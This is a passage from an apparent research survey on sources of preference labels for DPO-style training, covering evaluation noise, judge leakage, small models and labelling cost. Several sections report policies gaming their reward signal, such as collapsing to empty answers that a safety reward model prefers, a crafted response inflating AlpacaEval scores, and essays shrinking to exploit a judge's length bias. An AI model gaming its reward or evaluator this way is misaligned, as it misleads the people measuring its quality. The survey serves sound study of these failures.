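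Chen and colleagues say that policies trained on RightDiff's labels resist length shortcuts better than the alternatives. RightDiff 8B has the highest length-controlled score, but controlling for length lowers its score by 4.6 points, compared with 3.3 for Skywork. They also omit the style-controlled Arena-Hard results that the 2025 paper included, which makes RightDiff's lead on the raw measure harder to interpret.

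Even scores corrected for length can be manipulated. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zheng and colleagues, whose model gave the same specially crafted response to every prompt and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Ordinary DPO is unlikely to find that response, but the result shows that a high score doesn't guarantee useful answers.

A policy can also fail without anyone attacking the benchmark. Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with online DPO, using a reward model specialised in safety. The average length of its answers fell from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate, measured by the same reward model, had risen from 50% to over 70%. Empty answers are harmless, so the reward model scored them higher. Reading a few answers would have revealed the failure.

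A second evaluator guards against some of these problems. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) judged its policies with both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4.1 and found consistent gains. Agreement between two models from different developers is better evidence than a larger gain measured by only one, though both may still be biased toward long or confident answers.

Human evaluations are usually small. Galatolo and Beloucif asked four people to compare policies trained on HH-RLHF's original human labels with policies trained on labels from a lightweight probe. With DPO, the reviewers preferred the policy trained on human labels in 60.9% of comparisons for Gemma 3 4B and 65.1% for Llama 3.2 3B, and preferred the probe-trained policy in about 21%. With IPO, another preference loss, the probe-trained Llama model won 76.2% of comparisons. The study covered only 250 pairs,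 but such a large reversal suggests that the best label source for DPO may not be the best for another training method.

### How large must a difference be?

A win rate near 40% on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of instructions alone. Variation between training runs adds to this. When Oh and colleagues trained small policies for harmlessness three times each, with random selection and labels from Skywork-Reward-V2 or GPT-5 mini, the standard deviation of the win rate was between 1.2 and 3.2 points. Results for a 7-billion-parameter policy may vary less, but most papers don't measure this.

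If runs vary by 2 points, a researcher needs about 16 runs per source to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Four runs per source are enough for a difference of 4.4 points, the gap between Skywork and checklists on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The published table appears to contain one run per source. Its larger differences are probably real, but the top four methods on length-controlled AlpacaEval are within 1.0 point of each other, so their order is not informative. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that small differences on IFEval are probably noise.

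### Did the feedback cause the improvement?

An older criticism is that early gains from AI feedback may not have come from the feedback itself. Early open models often learned first from demonstrations by GPT-3.5 and then from preferences labelled by GPT-4. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the second stage mostly made up for the weaker model used in the first.

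"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" fine-tunes several pretrained models on a fixed set of prompts. One version of each model was trained only on GPT-3.5's answers. Another was trained on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then with DPO on GPT-4's preference labels for the rest. For most models, DPO raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did as well or better, without preference labels. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and labelled the pairs, DPO added little. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

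The strongest objection comes from later work on leakage, a judge's bias towards models trained on its own answers or labels. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, labelled the pairs and evaluated the results. Sharma and colleagues expected this to favour DPO, since the labelling and the evaluation used the same prompt. But Li and colleagues found far more leakage from supervised fine-tuning on a judge's answers than from DPO on its labels. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore have scored well partly because GPT-4 preferred answers that resembled its own.

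Later experiments also show that demonstrations from a strong model can't always replace preference labels. Viswanathan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model that also served as their judge. This lowered the 7B model's Arena-Hard score from 51.3 to 32.6 and its length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 36.2 to 33.3, whereas DPO on the judge's checklist labels raised both. Olmo 3 reports the same contrast with Qwen3 32B's answers.

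These results don't directly contradict Sharma and colleagues, who started from pretrained models. Those models had a lot to learn from good demonstrations, while the later policies had already learned to follow instructions. Tsai and colleagues point out that their experiments can't settle the matter either, because they never fine-tuned a policy on GPT-4o's answers alone. Sharma and colleagues also limited their claim to AI feedback. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so human preferences can add something that human demonstrations lack.

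Their experiments also show why a comparison of sources must keep the starting model fixed. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on pairs that included its own answers and 68.5% on pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 47.6% and 45.0% on the same two sets. Changing the starting model therefore shifted the win rate by more than 23 points, while changing whose answers it learned from shifted it by 2.6.

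### Comparisons with newer judges

Most of the labellers in these comparisons date from 2024, including ArmoRM, the older Skywork models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B. A plain prompt might work better with a newer judge that can tell two good answers apart, so checklists might add less. The RubricBench results with human-written rubrics suggest that good criteria would still help.

Oh and colleagues provide the closest comparison with newer sources, with three training runs for each. Their win rates again can't be used to compare sources, because each source judged the policy trained on its own labels. DeBERTa gave its Qwen3 1.7B policy a win rate of 97.9%, while Skywork-Reward-V2 gave its own 60.9%. The table therefore compares damage to general abilities, measured as the average change in benchmark accuracy (in points) after training for harmlessness with random selection.

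| Source of the labels | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (weak reward model) | −11.5 | −5.3 | −12.4 |
| Beaver 7B (safety reward model) | −1.3 | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The two stronger sources, a modern 8-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-5 mini, damaged none of the policies, and the differences between them are small. The training settings may have differed, however, because Oh and colleagues list a lower learning rate for GPT-5 judges than for reward models. The results also don't show which source produced more helpful or more harmless answers.

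Developers have moved to newer judges without publishing such comparisons. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, for example, describes labels from gpt-oss-120b, with separate prompts for helpfulness and safety, but doesn't compare them with labels from another source. No published study appears to compare a reward model, a plain judge, a rubric judge, an ensemble and people by training the same policy on the same pairs with each source's labels. Ensembles and human labels are the hardest to rank because the main table includes neither.

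## What changes for models of three billion parameters or fewer?

Most of the comparisons so far used policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and training on the same labels might affect a much smaller policy differently. A smaller policy's answers are worse, so both answers in an on-policy pair may be poor. It may lack the capacity to improve in several respects at once. A strong judge may reward qualities the policy can't produce. Because a small policy is cheap to train, labelling can take most of the budget.

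At least one ranking of sources holds for small models. In experiments by Curci and colleagues, judge-labelled pairs worked better than pairs labelled by model strength for OLMo 2 1B, as they did for six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Most other evidence at this size is about whether preference training works at all, rather than which labels work best.

### Three billion parameters beside seven and eight

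Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, trained Qwen and Llama models of two sizes on the same preference data, a mix of human labels and comparisons by GPT-4. They used DPO and, separately, DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In DAPO, the policy generated eight new answers to each prompt, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored them. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model with its starting point on three sets of open-ended questions. The table gives wins minus losses, averaged over the three sets, and the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, both in percentage points.

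| Policy | DPO, three question sets | DAPO, three question sets | DPO, AlpacaEval | DAPO, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | +5.8 | +7.0 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +5.5 | +12.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11.1 | +6.8 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.0 | +11.8 | +1.3 | +1.4 |

On the three question sets, DPO helped the 3B models at least as much as the larger ones, while DAPO helped them only a little over half as much. This is consistent with a small policy learning less from its own answers. But AlpacaEval doesn't show this pattern, and with only 480 questions in the three sets, each margin has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The results suggest that DPO still works at 3 billion parameters, but they are too imprecise to show whether it works better or worse than at 8 billion.

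Two other studies provide less evidence about small policies than their lists of models suggest. Cai and Li name Llama 3.2 1B as a model for DPO training, but the results in their tables are for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the Llama experiments, the 1B model generated the weaker answer in each pair. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) includes Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B, but only the Llama model had already been through preference training, so a difference between them can't be attributed to size.

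### Eighty-nine pairs for a 0.6-billion-parameter model

In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (November 2026), Dongwu Qian tried to make Qwen3 0.6B's short Chinese essays sound less formulaic. The policy wrote eight essays for each of 32 prompts. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, first had to pass a test on 16 pairs with known answers, and it got them all right. Qian kept only the pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict whichever essay came first.

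The first training run used 89 pairs and took 4.5 minutes of GPU time. On eight held-out prompts, the trained model won 18 comparisons with its starting point, tied 4 and lost 2. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 0.833, with a 95% interval of 0.708 to 0.938. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.498 to 0.490, which Qian treats as noise.

The same judge supplied the labels and evaluated the result, so the win rate shows that the policy learned the judge's preferences. Qian did not confirm that people share them. Part of the gain probably came from reducing repetition, the most common problem in the judge's comments. The measured repetition rate fell from 0.114 to zero.

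Qian then tried four more versions. Each started from the same model and drew on the same pool of essays, so these were separate attempts rather than rounds of iterative training.

| Training run | Pairs | Median length (characters) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 237 | |
| Plain DPO | 89 | 151 | win rate 0.833 |
| Plain DPO, more pairs | 240 | 75 | rejected as too short |
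| Plain DPO, lengths within 30 characters | 90 | 121 | rejected as too short |
| DPO with anchor, w = 0.3 | 240 | 173 | rejected for losing the new style |
| DPO with anchor, w = 0.1 | 240 | 156 | win rate 0.771 |

After training on 240 preference pairs, the model's essays shrank to a median of 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300. The judge had compared each pair in both orders, and it chose the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs where its two verdicts agreed. Requiring agreement corrects for position bias but not for length bias. This is reward hacking through a preference for shorter text, whereas most earlier examples involved a preference for longer text. Training on pairs of nearly equal length also shortened the essays, which Qian attributes to the brevity of conversational writing.

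The anchor in the last two runs is an extra term in the loss:

L = L(DPO) − w · log π(y⁺|x) / (length of y⁺).

The anchor rewards the policy for keeping the chosen essay probable in absolute terms, which plain DPO doesn't do. A weight of 0.3 overwhelmed the preference for a conversational style, while 0.1 preserved it. It is unclear how well the anchor restored length, because Qian's table and text disagree. In the table, the final model's essays are barely longer than those of the first run and a third shorter than the starting model's. The text gives higher medians for the last three runs (170, 246 and 213 characters), which would mean the anchor restored more of the length.

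In a direct comparison, the final model had a win rate of 0.479 against the first model, so the extra pairs showed no benefit under this judge. With 24 comparisons, the interval runs from 0.283 to 0.676, so there could still be a substantial difference between the models. Qian concludes that further gains would need new prompts, not more pairs from the same prompts.

### Preference training with GPT-2

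Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained an even smaller model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They needed no judge or reward model because their tasks came with correct answers. In the first task, the model decided whether two questions meant the same thing. Each preference pair used the correct label as the chosen answer and the incorrect label as the rejected one.

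Supervised fine-tuning on 283,011 examples reached 89.87% accuracy, and DPO afterwards raised this to 90.05%. DPO without supervised fine-tuning reached 89.46%. Each figure comes from one run, so the differences may be due to chance. DPO could add little in any case. The task has only two labels, so a preference for the correct one contains the same information as a demonstration.

The second task was to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines, with the original text as the chosen answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. DPO improved the overlap with the original by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. When Feng and Yang expanded the dataset from 65 pairs to 325 by adding more rejected continuations for the same prompts, the gain disappeared. More pairs from the same prompts hadn't helped Qwen3 0.6B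 either.

The choice between full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) affected scores more than the use of DPO did. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and, for each large matrix it adapts, trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to it. For a 768 by 768 matrix in GPT-2, the best LoRA setting trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.2 points after supervised training and by 1.6 after DPO, whereas DPO added only 0.2 points with full fine-tuning and 0.8 with LoRA. LoRA also didn't save time, because memory was not the bottleneck on the GPU used.

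These results don't rule out LoRA or DPO for small models. Qian used LoRA to change the style of a 0.6-billion-parameter model considerably. The loss in Feng and Yang's paper leaves out the reference model, so their method may not behave like standard DPO. Their clearest finding is that preference pairs add little when good supervised data already covers the task.

### When both answers are poor

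If a policy writes a good answer with probability q, five independent samples contain at least one good answer with probability

1 − (1 − q)⁵.

This is 97% when q is 0.5, 67% when it is 0.2 and only 23% when it is 0.05. When q is 0.05, both answers in most on-policy pairs would be poor. The delta learning experiments showed that such pairs can still help, but AIR's 8-billion-parameter policy learned much less from pairs with weak chosen answers.

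Liquid AI, which builds models for phones and other devices, supplements the policy's own answers with answers from other sources. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) covers four models with 350 million to 2.6 billion parameters and one with 8 billion that uses only some of its parameters for each token. For each of about a million conversations, the developers sampled five answers from the policy and added one or two from existing datasets. A jury of language models scored all the answers, and the best and worst became a preference pair. For instruction following, larger models then revised the chosen answers. The developers also included good answers from other models in supervised fine-tuning to bring the policy closer to them before preference training began. The report's account of this stage doesn't include measurements of what each step contributed.

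Very poor answers can also be useful as rejected answers if the policy often writes them. Small reasoning models commonly fall into a "doom loop", repeating the same text without reaching a conclusion. For *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, released in January 2026, Liquid AI generated five varied answers and one by always taking the most probable token. An AI judge selected the best as the chosen answer. If any answer looped, it became the rejected one, whatever the judge's score.

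| Training stage completed | Answers that loop |
|---|---|
| Training on reasoning examples | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.98% |
| DPO | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Supervised fine-tuning hardly changed the rate of looping because good demonstrations don't show the model what to avoid. DPO removed about 70% of the remaining loops. This result may be an exception to AIR's finding that pairs with very large score gaps do harm, because a policy that loops in 15% of its answers can improve a lot by learning to reject looping answers.

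Looping depends on more than model size. Labonne, Liquid AI's head of pre-training, says in his talk *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models* (2026) that the risk is greatest when a tiny model reasons at length about a task that is too hard for it. He reports a loop rate above 50% for Qwen3.5 0.8B under such conditions, but gives no matched comparison.

A preference pair can consist of two single tokens. In July 2026, Liquid AI described a method that finds the token at which a loop begins and trains the model to prefer sensible alternatives at that point. On an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, this reduced the rate of loops on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 10.2% to 1.4%. Targeting one token leaves most of the model's other behaviour unchanged, but it works only for faults with an identifiable starting point.

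### Can a small model learn several qualities at once?

Developers of small models often plan as if capacity were scarce. Labonne recommends fine-tuning small models for narrow tasks. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* is designed for extracting data and calling software tools, and the company advises against using it for mathematics, code or creative writing. For LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, the developers trained separate versions for different skills and merged their parameters, because training one model on all the skills at once often made them interfere with each other. The final model combines 25 of these versions.

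SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, became worse at handling long texts during post-training. Hugging Face traced the loss mainly to an earlier stage that concentrated on reasoning, and noted that the preference data contained no examples longer than 24,000 tokens. Merging the model with an earlier version, at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, restored the lost ability without adding parameters, so the loss doesn't show that preference training itself runs into a capacity limit.

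Preference training on a single quality can also leave other abilities intact. Benchmark accuracy did not fall when Oh and colleagues trained policies of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters for harmlessness with labels from a strong source. Feng and Yang suggest that preference training needs a larger model to be effective, but they tested only one size, and their sonnet dataset was tiny. A better test would train a small and a large policy on the same pairs, covering several qualities, and compare how much each policy improves on each quality.

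### Can the judge be too strong for the policy?

A wide gap in ability between the judge and the policy should matter little when the policy writes both answers, because the judge only picks between answers the policy can already produce. The gap matters more when a stronger model writes the chosen answer, because the policy may copy the answer's style without its substance.

The available evidence suggests that weak labels are the larger problem. In the same harmlessness experiments, labels from the weak reward model DeBERTa damaged small policies, while labels from GPT-5 mini did not. In RLTHF, Qwen2.5 3B did not improve when trained on GPT-4o's dialogue labels, but it did once some of those labels were replaced with better ones, which shows that the 3B policy could learn from these pairs.

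Labelling the data with a strong judge makes evaluation harder. Preference leakage was strongest in the smallest students, so a high win rate from the same judge is particularly weak evidence of a small model's quality.

### Reward sources in released small models

The developers of recent small models have not settled on one reward source.

| Model | Parameters | Source of the labels | Preference training |
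|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3B | AI judge for direct answers, model strength for reasoning | One round on fixed pairs |
| LFM2 | 0.35B to 8B | Jury of language models | One stage on fixed pairs |
| LFM2.5 Thinking | 1.2B | AI judge, with loops always rejected | One stage, then reinforcement learning |
| Ministral 3 | 3B and larger | Reward model | Online DPO |

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models from Mistral AI. The developers train the reasoning versions with reinforcement learning and then online DPO. During online DPO, they remove the written reasoning before the reward model scores an answer, so a policy can't raise its score by making its reasoning look more impressive.

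The published comparisons concern the training method more than the labels. Hugging Face reports that SmolLM3 did better with anchored preference optimisation (APO), a variant of DPO, than with DPO, but its announcement gives no figures. APO separately raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's, whereas DPO controls only the gap between them. LFM2's training objective can combine a similar term with a DPO loss that divides each answer's implicit reward by its length. Qian's anchor has a related purpose. Three small-model projects modified DPO in this way, which suggests that plain DPO was not stable enough for them, but larger models can have the same problem.

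The weight β on the penalty for drifting from the reference model also needs tuning. The *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) describes using the recipe of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with β lowered to 0.01 and a smaller learning rate. It reports that these changes made training more stable and improved the result. LFM2 uses a β of 5.0, but its loss divides by length, so for two answers of 500 tokens each, the equivalent value is also 0.01 (5.0 / 500).

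Some newer small models rely less on preference pairs. Liquid AI credits LFM2.5-350M's improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning and an increase in pretraining from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens. Its score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose from 18.2 to 40.7. A Hugging Face summary of the training of LFM2.5-2.6B, released in August 2026, lists no general preference stage. Instead, the developers train a specialist teacher for each domain, and the teachers give the small model feedback on every token of its own answers. The developers then train the small model with reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools.

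### When labelling costs more than training

A smaller policy is cheaper to train, but a judge costs the same to run whatever the size of the policy. A common rule of thumb is that reading a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6. One DPO pass over a pair also requires the reference model to read both answers, so a policy with N parameters needs about 8N operations per token. If a reward source with M parameters scores k answers of similar length and the developer trains on one pair, then

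labelling compute / training compute = (k · 2M) / (2 · 8N) = kM / (8N).

The table gives this ratio for six answers per prompt, as in Liquid AI's recipe.

| Policy | 0.6B reward model | 8B reward model | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.06 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| 3B | 0.15 | 2 | 18 |
| 1B | 0.45 | 6 | 53 |
| 0.35B | 1.3 | 17 | 150 |

The estimate leaves out the prompts and the compute needed to sample the answers. A judge that writes an explanation needs more compute than the table shows, while one that uses only some of its parameters for each token needs less. A second pass over the same pairs roughly halves the ratio.

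Actual training runs show a similar imbalance between grading and training. In the checklist study, grading took about 30 times as long as training the 7-billion-parameter policy. Training a 1-billion-parameter policy on the same pairs would take about a seventh as long, but grading would take the same time. For LFM2, the jury scored six or seven million answers. The filtered dataset of about 700,000 conversations was enough for only about 680 parameter updates, with two passes over the data and 2,048 pairs per update.

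The absolute cost of labeling can still be low. Qian's 382 candidate pairs required only 764 verdicts. A developer who releases models in four sizes can also label existing answers once and use those labels to train all four. On-policy answers differ for each model, so the developer has to label them separately.
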